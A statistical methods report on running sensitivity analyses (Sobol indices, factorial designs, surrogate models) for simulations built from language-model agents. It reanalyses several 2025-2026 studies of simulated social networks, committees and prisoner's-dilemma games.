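| 1 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0 |

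Even with 20 replicates, the file format appears to have a larger effect than the evidence actually has. Correcting this by averaging therefore takes many runs in the Saltelli scheme, because every replicate repeats the whole design. The same caution applies whenever an analyst uses Jansen's formula on estimated quantities, as *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) does with the output of a stochastic model.

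A cheaper cure is to estimate the noise and subtract it. The noise variance is half the average squared difference between two runs with the same settings. If J is half the average squared difference in Jansen's formula and σ² is the noise variance, the corrected total index is

STᵢ = (Jᵢ − σ²) / (V − σ²)

For the persona, this is (0.2375 − 0.205) / (0.25 − 0.205) = 0.72, the correct value. With two-level factors, the swaps that change nothing serve as the repeated runs, so no additional runs are needed as long as the program actually reruns them.

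The correction subtracts one large number from another, so it needs an accurate estimate of the noise. If the estimate is 5% too high, at 0.215, the persona's total index becomes 0.64 and the file format's becomes −0.29. An error of this size is quite likely, because the standard error of a noise estimate from 512 pairs of runs is also about 5%.

The experimenter can also leave the noise in and report it as a component of the variance. For single runs of the committee, the shares are 9% for the persona, 4% for speaking order, 4% for the interaction between them, 1% for the evidence and 82% for noise. These shares add up to 100% and show how little the settings help predict what a particular committee will do. The corrected indices show what changes the probability of choosing A. A report can give both, but it has to say which outcome each index describes, because the persona accounts for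 9% of the variance in single runs and 50% of the variance in the probability of choosing A.

### Why a fixed seed rarely solves the problem

Researchers can remove noise from older agent-based models by giving every run the same random seed. Magliocca, McConnell and Walls (2018), in *Integrating Global Sensitivity Approaches to Deconstruct Spatial and Temporal Sensitivities*, did so in a simulation of coastal housing, keeping all random draws the same except the experimental inputs. Jansen's formula then works as intended, although strictly speaking, the indices apply only to that seed.

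Most language models in simulations run on their providers' servers, and the user cannot control them to this degree. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) notes that most providers either offer no seed or do not keep results reproducible when their infrastructure changes. The study ran each combination of model, method and task 30 times. With the temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks its words) set to zero, scores varied about as much as at 0.7, and in several cases more.

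A model run on the experimenter's own computer can be fully reproducible, but fixing the seed still does not make two different prompts comparable. Changing one word in the prompt alters the probabilities of the words that follow, and after a few sentences the two discussions may have little in common. If one happens to end with A and the other with B, an experimenter who used a single seed would attribute this chance difference to the wording. Averaging over many seeds avoids this error.

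The harness seed, by contrast, does reproduce the same random draws, because the harness is ordinary code. The program should save this seed but change it for each run. Reusing one seed would unintentionally give every run the same shuffled speaking order.

Providers may also update a model during an experiment. If the program has finished all the runs with one persona and none with the other by then, the update looks like an effect of the persona. Running every combination once before starting the second replicates prevents this, and so does randomizing the order of all the runs.

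### Counting runs instead of agents

One hundred agents in the same run are not 100 independent observations, because they read one another's messages and share the run's schedule and chance events. Zheng and colleagues' comparison of conversation with private writing therefore has a sample size of eight and five runs per scenario, even though each run had eight agents.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this matters. If any two agents in a run have a correlation of ρ in their votes once the settings are given, m agents are worth only

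m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With five agents and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1.7 votes. An analyst who treats 320 runs as 1,600 separate votes will then report standard errors that are too small by a factor of 1.7. With 1,000 agents and a correlation of only 0.1, a run is worth about ten independent votes, and adding another 1,000 agents hardly changes that.

The analyst should therefore reduce each run to one number and compare runs. That number can still be calculated from all the agents. For example, the share of agents that vote for A is usually less noisy than whether A won, though it is a different outcome and suits different claims. If the budget allows more model calls, it is generally better to add runs than to enlarge the groups, unless the claim is about large groups.

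### Starting with one factor at a time

Agent-based modellers often recommend varying one factor at a time before any global analysis. This cannot detect interactions, but it shows the shape of an effect, which a Sobol index does not. For example, if the committee's notes come in five strengths, a plot of the vote against strength might rise steadily, or stay flat and then jump between the third and fourth levels. The index for evidence could be the same in both cases. A jump suggests a threshold worth covering with more levels in the main experiment. If the plot is flat because the committee always chooses A, the experimenter learns early that the outcome has no variance to divide.

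One-at-a-time runs are therefore useful as a pilot for finding errors in the code and choosing the settings. They are often the whole analysis, which is a problem. Borgonovo, Pangallo and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis of agent-based models*, reviewed this literature and found that most authors vary a few selected parameters one at a time to check that their main conclusion holds.

Morris screening, which Max Morris introduced in 1991, extends the one-at-a-time approach to many baselines. The program starts from a random combination of settings and changes one factor at a time until it has changed each factor once. This takes k + 1 runs for k factors and gives one effect per factor. The program repeats the procedure from, say, 20 random starting points and averages the absolute size of each factor's effects. Ten factors then take 220 runs, compared with 6,144 for the Saltelli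 scheme with N = 512. The averages rank the factors but do not divide the variance among them, so researchers usually use the method to discard unimportant factors before an analysis that needs more runs.

Noise affects Morris screening in the same way as Jansen's formula, because an absolute difference between two noisy votes can't be negative.

| Factor | Average absolute change in probability | Average absolute change between single votes |
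|---|---|---|
| Persona leaning | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Speaking order | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Evidence | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| File format (inert) | 0 | 0.41 |

With 20 starting points, chance would easily reverse the ranking in the last column. The experimenter has to average replicates at each point, which takes up many of the runs the design would otherwise save. Averaging the signed changes instead would cancel the noise, but also real effects that go in opposite directions under different conditions, so a factor that acts only through interactions could seem to have no effect.

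### Factorial designs for lists of settings

A full factorial design runs every combination of settings. This is impossible when inputs are continuous and impractical when there are many inputs, so the Saltelli scheme samples combinations instead. But many factors in an LLM-agent simulation have few settings, such as two personas, two turn rules or three models. Four factors with two settings each have only 16 combinations.

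Borgonovo and colleagues recommend factorial designs for agent-based models because these models contain procedures, such as the rule for who may take part in a decision, as well as numerical parameters, such as the number of agents. Varying only the parameters leaves a large part of the model untested, so they treat alternative procedures as the levels of a categorical factor.

One study varied three procedures and seven parameters of the Garbage Can Model, a well-known simulation of organisations in which people, problems, solutions and occasions for a decision meet by chance. This gave 11,664 combinations, each run 100 times. The outcome was the share of decisions that solve a problem. The most influential factor was the procedure that determined whether a problem could come up on any occasion or only on those of matching importance. The strongest interaction was between this procedure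 and the number of occasions, so an analysis of the parameters alone would have missed it. More occasions usually raised the share of decisions that solve a problem, but lowered it in 26.5% of the comparisons.

Borgonovo and colleagues ran the Garbage Can Model almost 1.2 million times, which was feasible only because each run is quick. If each run made 200 language-model calls, the same experiment would need 233 million calls. For slow simulators, they suggest grouping factors, running only part of the factorial design, or fitting a fast approximation to the results.

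A fractional factorial design uses only a chosen subset of the factor combinations, so some effects cannot be told apart. In the earlier four-factor committee, the fourth factor is agent type R (thinking mode on or off), and the two interaction terms are 0.10·O·P and 0.05·E·R.

The usual half fraction keeps the eight combinations in which R equals the product O·P·E. In all eight, E·R equals O·P, since E·E is always 1. The analyst therefore gets one coefficient of 0.15 for both interactions, and can't tell how much of it comes from the interaction between thinking and evidence, the only one that bears on reasoning, and how much from the interaction between speaking order and persona. The experimenter should list the interactions that matter to the claim and choose a fraction that keeps them separate.

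In the committee, the half fraction would not even save money. Eight combinations with 40 replicates each take 320 runs, as do 16 with 20, so the two designs cost the same. They are also equally precise, because the precision of a coefficient depends on the total number of runs. Fractional designs become worthwhile when there are many factors. Ten two-level factors have 1,024 combinations, but a suitable set of 128 can estimate every main effect and every pairwise interaction, provided that interactions among three or more factors are negligible.

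### Random designs with a fitted surrogate

When there are too many settings for a factorial, the analyst can draw combinations at random, as Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues did for their 595 runs, and then fit a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the outcome from the settings. Because the surrogate takes almost no time to run, the analyst can apply the Saltelli scheme to its predictions with as many rows as needed. A surrogate that predicts probabilities also averages out much of the noise.

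*From Model-Based Screening to Data-Driven Surrogates* (Saves, Mastio and colleagues, April 2026) describes such a workflow. Its example is a simulation of foxes, bandicoots (their prey) and grass, with rule-based agents and 13 numerical inputs.

1. They drew 650 combinations, spread evenly over the ranges of the inputs, and ran each five times. In 60% of the runs, both species died out.
2. A linear model explained 43% of the variance. A decision tree identified ranges in which extinction was almost certain.
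3. They excluded those ranges, drew 650 new combinations and ran each 20 times, for 13,000 runs. Both species survived in 58% of them.
4. They trained a small neural network to predict how a run would end, then computed Sobol indices for its predicted probability that both species survive.

The first-order indices were low, and 69% of the variance came from interactions between inputs. The energy that bandicoots gain from eating had a first-order index of 7.6% and a total index of 45.9%, but it accounted for only 0.09% of the variance in a linear model of the same runs. Screening the inputs with the linear model would have discarded the most important one.

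The 69% describes the network's predictions, not the simulation itself. The network classified 80.1% of runs correctly, against a ceiling of 89.6% that Saves and colleagues estimated from the replicates, so it missed some of the pattern. The 69% also depends on the ranges they kept. The proportion of land open to hunting accounted for 25.7% of the variance in the first linear model but only 3.0% in the second, after they removed its most lethal values. The predator–prey results show that a linear screening can fail badly. Interactions may be equally important among language-model agents, but these results can't establish that.

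Two of their steps need adjustment for a committee. They chose 20 replicates with the formula (1.96·s / 0.1)², which gives the number of runs needed to estimate the mean outcome of one combination of settings to within 0.1, where s is the standard deviation between runs. For an evenly split yes-or-no vote, s is 0.5 and the formula gives 97 runs. They also found that 4.7% of first-stage runs differed from the typical result for the same settings, and they treat this percentage as the noise share of the variance. The two can be very different. In the three-factor committee, 32.5% of votes differ from the more likely result for the same settings, while noise makes up 82% of the variance.

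The choice of surrogate depends on the inputs. Norton, Bergman and colleagues (2025) review the options in *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations*. Kriging, which predicts an outcome from the outcomes at nearby inputs, also estimates its own uncertainty, but it can fail at sudden tipping points. Neural networks can represent such jumps but typically need a lot of training data. Kriging is also hard to apply to prompts, because five persona texts have no obvious distances between them. For a few hundred runs with short lists of settings, a regression that includes the pairwise interactions is often the most sensible surrogate.

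The analyst should test any surrogate on combinations that are not in its training data. All the replicates of a combination must go in either the training data or the test data, as in the procedure of Saves and colleagues. If they are split between the two, the surrogate can score well by memorizing the combination's output.

### A budget for four factors

Suppose the results follow the earlier formula for the four-factor committee and each run takes about 200 model calls, as it would if 20 agents each acted ten times. The Saltelli scheme with N = 512 takes 512 × 6 = 3,072 runs, or 614,400 calls. A full factorial with 20 replicates takes 16 × 20 = 320 runs, or 64,000 calls.

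The factorial is also more precise. The next table shows how well each design estimates the persona's contribution to the variance, which is 0.0225.

| Design | Runs | Model calls | Standard error of the persona's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saltelli scheme, N = 512 | 3,072 | 614,400 | 0.015 |
| Factorial, 20 replicates | 320 | 64,000 | 0.008 |
| Factorial, 192 replicates | 3,072 | 614,400 | 0.002 |

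The factorial has half the error of the Saltelli scheme with about a tenth of the runs. Every run in a factorial helps estimate every coefficient, whereas the Saltelli formula for one factor uses only three of the six matrices and multiplies noisy votes together. The Saltelli error assumes that the analyst first subtracts the mean from every outcome. Without this step, the error is about 40% larger. Averaging 20 replicates of each row in the Saltelli scheme would take over 12 million calls, and an inert factor would still get a total index of almost 0.2.

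An experimenter who has already completed a Saltelli design with two-level factors can analyse it as a factorial. Its 3,072 runs contain each of the 16 combinations about 192 times, so a regression on all the runs recovers most of the lost precision. The Saltelli scheme remains a good choice for continuous inputs and for fast, noise-free simulators such as a fitted surrogate.

Even the factorial can miss small effects. A coefficient is half the difference between the average outcomes at a factor's two settings. Its standard error with n runs is at most √(0.25 / n), which is 0.028 for 320 runs. The coefficients of evidence (E) and its interaction with thinking (E·R) are both 0.05, about 1.8 times the standard error, or twice if we leave out the variance that the factors explain. Each of these effects would be statistically significant in only about half of such experiments, while the effects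 of speaking order and persona would be clear in nearly all of them. A researcher could thus conclude that the agents ignore their notes when the experiment was too small to detect the effect.

To detect a coefficient of 0.05 in about 80% of experiments, the factorial needs about 50 replicates, which is 800 runs or 160,000 calls. This is still about a quarter of the calls that the Saltelli scheme needs. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many runs, so the experimenter should decide which effect would matter before setting the number of runs. A pilot with five replicates of each combination can provide the noise estimate. Adding runs until an effect becomes significant, instead of setting the number in advance, makes false positives more likely.

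Noise also inflates the indices from a factorial, though far less than in the Saltelli scheme. Each squared coefficient is too large, on average, by its squared standard error, which is about 0.0006 for 320 runs. The analyst can subtract this amount from each squared coefficient before adding them up. Without this correction, the total index of a factor with no effect would include this bias from each of the eight terms that contain the factor.

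### Intervals and negative estimates

An index without a confidence interval is hard to interpret, particularly when it comes from a few hundred runs. The usual way to compute the interval is the bootstrap, which resamples the existing results with replacement, recomputes the indices, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The interval for each index is the range that contains the middle 95% of its recomputed values.

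The program has to draw independent units. In a factorial design, these are the runs within each combination. In the Saltelli scheme, they are whole rows of k + 2 runs, because the formulas compare runs within a row. Drawing individual agents would make the intervals too narrow.

A bootstrap interval accounts for chance but not for bias. For the inert file format with N = 512, the interval would run from about 0.73 to 0.91, a narrow range that excludes the true value of zero. The analyst therefore has to correct for noise within each bootstrap sample.

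Estimates can also take values that are impossible for shares of variance. *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) points out that the usual formulas can give a total index smaller than the first-order index, which cannot happen with the true values when the factors are independent. First-order estimates can also be negative. In the four-factor committee with N = 512 and single runs, the estimate for evidence would be negative in about 43% of experiments, even though evidence has a real effect.

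A negative estimate means that the index is too small for the experiment to distinguish from zero. The analyst should report it unchanged, with its interval. Replacing negative values with zero makes the average estimate too high. If the program does this in every bootstrap sample, the interval may shrink to almost nothing, and readers may conclude that the experiment has proved the factor irrelevant. If many intervals extend below zero, the experiment needs more runs or fewer factors.

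## What published experiments can and cannot show

Five published studies vary the design of LLM-agent simulations and measure the effect on the group, so we can judge them by the steps in the previous sections.

- Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues ran an artificial social network whose agents post, reply and answer surveys about their opinions.
- *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* reports 991 runs of a similar network, nearly all with 100 agents, in which the experimenter controls the agents' personalities.
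- Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, extended the experiments in their earlier position paper. They used pairs of agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a social network of 100 agents.
- Savcisens, Dies and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network*, had 48 agents judge medical statements after reading a summary of their neighbours' judgements.
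- Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had small groups discuss ideas and write research proposals.

### Shares of variance when several factors vary

Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues' design is the closest of the five to a Sobol analysis. For each of 595 runs, they randomised seven factors: the number of agents (64 to 4,096), the base model, the type of network, whether like-minded agents start close together, whether agents see their own survey answers, whether a biased news account takes part, and the mix of personas. They report eta squared, an estimate of the first-order index, for the two leading factors of each outcome.

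| Outcome | Leading factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agents that change opinion between surveys | Number of agents, 0.23 | Model, 0.20 |
| Change in consensus over the run | Model, 0.09 | Seeing own survey answers, 0.03 |
| How easily a classifier recognises the posts as machine-written | Model, 0.27 | Seeing own survey answers, 0.26 |
| Change in how far like-minded agents are connected | Starting positions, 0.09 | Number of agents, 0.04 |

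For each outcome, the factors' shares of the variance add up to much less than one. For consensus, the second factor's share is 0.028 and none of the five unlisted factors can have a larger one, so the seven shares total at most 26% of the variance. The rest comes from interactions, run-to-run noise and the choice among three survey questions. We can't tell how much each of these contributes, because the seven factors have 1,024 combinations and most were run once or not at all.

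The model's share of the variance depends on which models are included. Four models were fine-tuned (trained further) on social media posts, but 72 runs used one of them without fine-tuning, and the agents in those runs changed their opinions only about a quarter as often. The published means and standard deviations reproduce the reported 0.09 and 0.27 only if these 72 runs count as a fifth model. Without them, the model's share is about 0.08 for consensus and 0.17 for recognisable posts. For opinion changes, the averages of the four fine-tuned models imply that the number of agents accounts for more than five times as much variance as the model does. The paper's conclusion that the base model is "the single most influential factor" therefore rests partly on including the runs without fine-tuning.

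The 523 runs with fine-tuned models contain more information than the published shares. They are enough to fit a regression with every factor and every pair of factors, which would have 83 coefficients and give approximate total indices.

Reanalysis cannot recover the effect of inputs that stayed fixed. One survey question asked whether agents would rather vote for a candidate who prioritizes economic growth or one who prioritizes the environment. When the question named growth first, 89% chose growth, compared with 71% when it named the environment first. The runs used to calculate the variance shares all had the same order, so the shares do not include this effect.

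In 120 of the runs in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, agents discussed six political topics, and the mix of personalities had one of 15 settings. The mix accounts for 53% of the variance in how widely opinions differ, and the topic for 12%. The other 35% combines interactions between mix and topic with noise. An analyst could separate the two because the study ran each setting eight times. Some of the 35% is probably interaction, since the average results of the 15 settings were more than twice as far apart for gun control as for immigration. The significance tests appear to treat the 720 topic results as independent, although each run produced six of them. This makes the shares look more certain than they are.

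Savcisens and colleagues ran every combination of four kinds of group, 32 networks and 20 statements, or 2,560 runs in total. In the first kind of group, all agents had the same model and the same role label. The second kind added random labels such as "chemist". The third added 14 specialised versions of the model, and the fourth matched the labels to the specialities. Adding labels had little effect on the growth of consensus, while adding specialists had a large effect. The reported effect sizes (Cohen's d of 0.41 and 1.41) correspond to about 4% and 33% of the variance if the two kinds of group in each comparison are equally likely. However, every group of the first kind and 65% of those of the second kind began in complete agreement, so their consensus could not grow.

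They also report variance shares for influence, defined as how far an agent's neighbours move in the direction the agent has just moved, compared with what random connections would produce. The agent's identity accounts for 5.75% of the variance in groups with specialists and random labels, and 2.95% when the labels match. An agent keeps its model, label and place in the network across all 20 statements, so its identity includes all three. These shares describe differences in influence between agents, so they can't be compared with the shares for consensus.

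### Interactions that change the conclusion

The personality study also crossed two traits, openness and agreeableness. Raising openness increased the variance of opinions from 0.53 to 1.38 in groups with low agreeableness, but reduced it from 0.97 to 0.44 in groups with high agreeableness. Openness alone accounts for 5% of the variation between these four averages, agreeableness alone for 11% and their interaction for 84%. The total index of openness is therefore 0.89.

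This interaction appeared in three of the four models where the personality prompts were shown to work. In the fourth, Qwen2.5-7B, raising openness added the same 0.49 at both levels of agreeableness. In the main model, Llama-3.1-8B, the interaction stayed statistically significant in only three of nine reanalyses that each left out one combination of traits, so the results from the two larger models are more convincing.

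Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues found that the effect of giving agents access to their own survey answers depended on the language model. Agents based on Qwen lost 0.107 of their consensus without access and 0.004 with it. Agents based on Minitaur, a version of Llama trained to imitate human choices, lost 0.095 either way.

Chen and colleagues compared five kinds of group, using the Vendi score to estimate how many clearly different ideas a set of proposals contains. Groups of early-career researchers without a leader scored 8.08, and interdisciplinary groups of experts scored 4.65. These groups differed in hierarchy as well as seniority, so their scores don't show whether junior personas make groups more creative. When all the agents communicated as equals, senior personas produced more diverse proposals than junior ones. Separating the effects of seniority and hierarchy requires an experiment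 that crosses seniority with communication structure.

The Vendi score also affects the number of observations, because it describes a set of proposals, not a single run. The study included 50 discussions on each of 20 topics for every setting. If the analyst scores the 50 proposals on each topic together, each setting provides 20 outcomes, not 1,000.

### Why changing one factor at a time cannot give Sobol indices

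Ye and colleagues mostly changed one factor at a time, with 30 runs per condition and four models. In the prisoner's dilemma, they presented the same strategic persona to the agents in plain sentences, in a bullet list or in a table. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with plain sentences and in 23.0% with bullets. The next table gives the change in cooperation in percentage points.

| Model | From sentences to bullets | From sentences to a table |
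|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

The three versions differ slightly in meaning. The bullet list makes staying competitive a separate instruction, while the sentences mention it in passing. But the table does too, and it hardly changed GPT-5.2's behaviour, so this difference can't explain the drop by itself. The drop could also come from unreadable replies, which the program counted as defections after one retry.

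In the social network, two metrics measured how strongly agents' replies and reposts favoured agents with the same stance. Stance assortativity corrects for chance, and the other metric is the uncorrected share of interactions within a stance group. Raising the activation probability from 0.3 to 0.5 increased both metrics in all four models.

Each comparison keeps the other factors at one baseline and has its own variance, so these results are not Sobol indices. If paired runs with the same seed are otherwise unrelated, the published confidence intervals for Claude Haiku 4.5 imply that activation probability accounts for roughly 70% of the variance in assortativity when only it varies, and the length of the agents' memory for roughly 60% when only that varies. These shares add up to about 130%, but the first-order indices of independent factors in one experiment cannot add up to more than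 100%.

To turn the differences into comparable shares, we have to assume that the effects are additive. A factor with two equally likely settings whose averages differ by d then contributes d²/4 to the variance. The next table uses this rule to divide the variance in assortativity that four factors would produce together, excluding noise.

| Model | Persona layout | Activation probability | Memory length | Feed size |
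|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 60% | 33% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3% | 56% | 41% | 0% |

On this assumption, which the experiment cannot test, activation probability matters most in three of the four models.

One part of the study does cross two factors. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents saw earlier rounds as either a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. For GPT-5.2, adding the statistics lowered cooperation by 1.3 points with a table and raised it by 1.8 points with a narrative. The choice of table or narrative accounts for about 89% of the variance between the four averages, the statistics for less than 1%, and the interaction for about 11%. These effects are small, at most 6 points, but four conditions were enough to estimate an interaction.

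They also tested the persona layouts against fixed strategies, such as always defecting. For GPT-5.2, replacing sentences with bullets changed cooperation by an average of 27 points against these strategies and by 75 points against another language-model agent. Replacing sentences with a table changed it by 59 points against the fixed strategies but by only 1 point against another agent. Testing a prompt on a single agent can therefore understate or overstate its effect in a group.

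### Changes that a claim should survive

Whether a large effect counts against a claim depends on the kind of change that produced it. Ye and colleagues call a change context-relevant if it has a meaningful counterpart in human behaviour or in social theory. If a result is sensitive to such a change, the claim holds only under some conditions. For instance, echo chambers might form only where like-minded people are already connected. Using bullets instead of prose is a context-irrelevant change, so sensitivity to it suggests that the result depends on how the researchers built the simulation.

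This is different from the distinction between inputs a reasoner should use and inputs it should ignore. For example, a network's structure is relevant to a claim about echo chambers even if no agent reasons about it.

The paper offers a checklist called TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits in LLM Simulations) to help researchers find changes worth testing. Five of its categories cover how a program presents the same simulation to the agents, such as layout and wording, and eight cover the simulation itself, such as the model, memory and network. A companion form, the Social Simulation Audit Card, has five steps.

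1. State the claim.
2. Classify the possible changes by type and relevance.
3. Record which changes to test, and what would count as the claim surviving them, before seeing the results.
4. Report the size and uncertainty of each effect.
5. Label the claim robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive or inconclusive.

Ye and colleagues applied the card to their own GPT-5.2 results. They labelled the claim that agents cooperate stably as implementation-sensitive, because changing the persona layout could overturn it. They labelled the claim that an echo chamber forms as inconclusive, because they had no criterion for how much same-stance interaction makes an echo chamber. They could have reached a verdict if they had chosen a threshold before the runs.

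The classification in step 2 can be disputed. Ye and colleagues treat activation probability as irrelevant to the echo-chamber claim, but people differ in how often they use social media, and *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* justifies its activation rule on similar grounds. If activation is relevant, the same result limits the claim to certain levels of activity rather than making it an artefact. TRAILS also lists turn order as part of the simulation, but lists one aspect of it, which agent speaks first, as a matter of presentation too. Who speaks first can change the choices of ideal reasoners, so an analyst should usually treat it as part of the simulation.

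### How far the experiments tested the schedule

Savcisens and colleagues had all agents update simultaneously in every run, and Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues used one activation rule throughout. In the second study, though, changing the number of agents also changed how often each one acted. With ten picks per step and 250 steps between surveys, each agent was picked about 39 times on average in a group of 64, but only 0.6 times in a group of 4,096. In the largest groups, at least 39% of agents read and wrote nothing between two surveys, so they had little reason to change their answers.

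Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues call the effect of group size on opinion changes a likely artefact of the survey timing. This would explain why opinion changes became rarer as groups grew from 256 to 4,096 agents, but not why they were slightly more common with 256 agents than with 64 in all four fine-tuned models. Surveying each agent after a fixed number of turns, instead of after a fixed number of steps, would separate the effect of group size from that of activity.

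The activation test by Ye and colleagues has a similar problem. Over 15 rounds, raising the activation probability from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the average number of turns per agent from 4.5 to 7.5. Their network measures accumulate over the run, so the effect could come from the extra turns.

The personality study halved the activation probability and raised it by half, with three runs per setting, but checked only whether the effects of personality kept their direction. High openness reduced the variance of opinions in all nine comparisons, which also covered changes to the network, memory and model, so the study calls this effect robust. The size of the reduction, however, ranged from 0.07 to 0.31. Checking the direction can support the claim that openness narrows opinions, but it can't show how much the schedule matters.

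None of these four studies compared simultaneous with sequential action, as Dochkina did for whole protocols, or varied who speaks first, as Xu and colleagues did.

### Evidence about reasoning

The personality study tested whether groups combine evidence by having agents choose between two candidates. All the agents knew eight facts that favoured the weaker candidate, and each also knew two of the less widely known facts, most of which favoured the stronger one. No agent could identify the better candidate alone. After discussion, only about 12% of answers were correct.

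The agents' wrong choices could reflect a failure of reasoning or of communication. An agent that never reads the decisive facts will choose wrongly however well it reasons. Giving some agents all the facts in one prompt would distinguish the two explanations. If those agents chose correctly, the problem would be that the facts did not spread.

In the same runs, agents privately estimated real-world quantities before and after discussion, and their estimates barely changed. The differences in accuracy between groups therefore came mainly from the agents' initial estimates. A private-writing control like that of Zheng and colleagues would show whether agreeable agents' political opinions also converge when the agents don't talk to one another.

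Savcisens and colleagues read each agent's belief from the probabilities that its model assigned to the possible answers. The agents saw how many neighbours agreed, together with their role labels, but no arguments, so the study can't test how agents respond to arguments. For comparison, a simpler statistical model that predicted each agent's next belief from its current one and the distribution of beliefs in the whole group reproduced the course of consensus with 91% to 99% fidelity.

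This makes the pattern of consensus weak evidence of reasoning. But the agents saw their neighbours' beliefs, never the distribution of beliefs in the whole group, and a version based on neighbours' beliefs was 1 to 3 percentage points less accurate.

Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues included a biased news account in their simulation and found that it had no measurable effect on agents' opinions. The agents may have ignored its content, or a single account among as many as 4,096 agents may have reached too few of them. A comparison with simpler agents could help distinguish these explanations, but the study does not include one.

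In the prisoner's dilemma of Ye and colleagues, the persona layout clearly changed behaviour, but neither cooperation rate is evidence of better reasoning. The agents knew the game would last ten rounds, so the standard game-theoretic solution is to defect throughout, although two agents that always cooperate earn three times as much as two that always defect.

### Results from models that newer ones have replaced

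Most of these experiments used small or superseded models. Savcisens and colleagues ran their agents on versions of Llama 3 and 3.1, which date from 2024, although they proofread their paper with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues used Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The personality study used models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, chosen to run on one consumer graphics card. Ye and colleagues used the commercial models GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, which all have successors.

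The effects may be larger or smaller in current models. In the personality study, the interaction between openness and agreeableness appeared at 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters but not at 7, and its strength did not follow model size. Estimating sensitivity indices for a newer model therefore requires new runs, though the earlier results help in choosing which factors to vary.

### The five studies compared

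A full analysis of this report's question would sample the schedule, the protocol and the initial information independently in the same runs. The first four studies in the table did not do this, and neither did Downes and colleagues' replication of the naming game, which changed one detail at a time.

| Study | What varied | Varied jointly? | Replication | Main figures | Test of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
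| Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues | Seven factors, including model, group size and network; same activation rule throughout | Yes, at random | 595 runs, most combinations once or never | Opinion changes: group size 0.23, model 0.20. Consensus: model 0.09 | None |
| Ye and colleagues | Persona layout, framing, memory, activation probability, feed and network | Mostly one at a time | 30 runs per condition | Cooperation of 98% or 23% in GPT-5.2, depending on layout; no variance shares | None |
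| *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* | Personality mix and topic; activation probability as a check | In part | 3 to 8 runs per setting | Spread of opinions: personality mix 0.53, topic 0.12 | A task that required agents to pool facts |
| Savcisens and colleagues | Models, role labels, networks and statements; always simultaneous | Yes, fully crossed | One run per combination, 2,560 in total | Influence: agent identity 0.06 and 0.03 in groups with specialists | Comparison with simple statistical rules |
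| Chen and colleagues | Seniority, group structure and group size | In part | 50 discussions on each of 20 topics per setting | Diversity score of 8.1 for junior groups and 4.7 for interdisciplinary ones | Outcome is diversity of ideas, not use of evidence |
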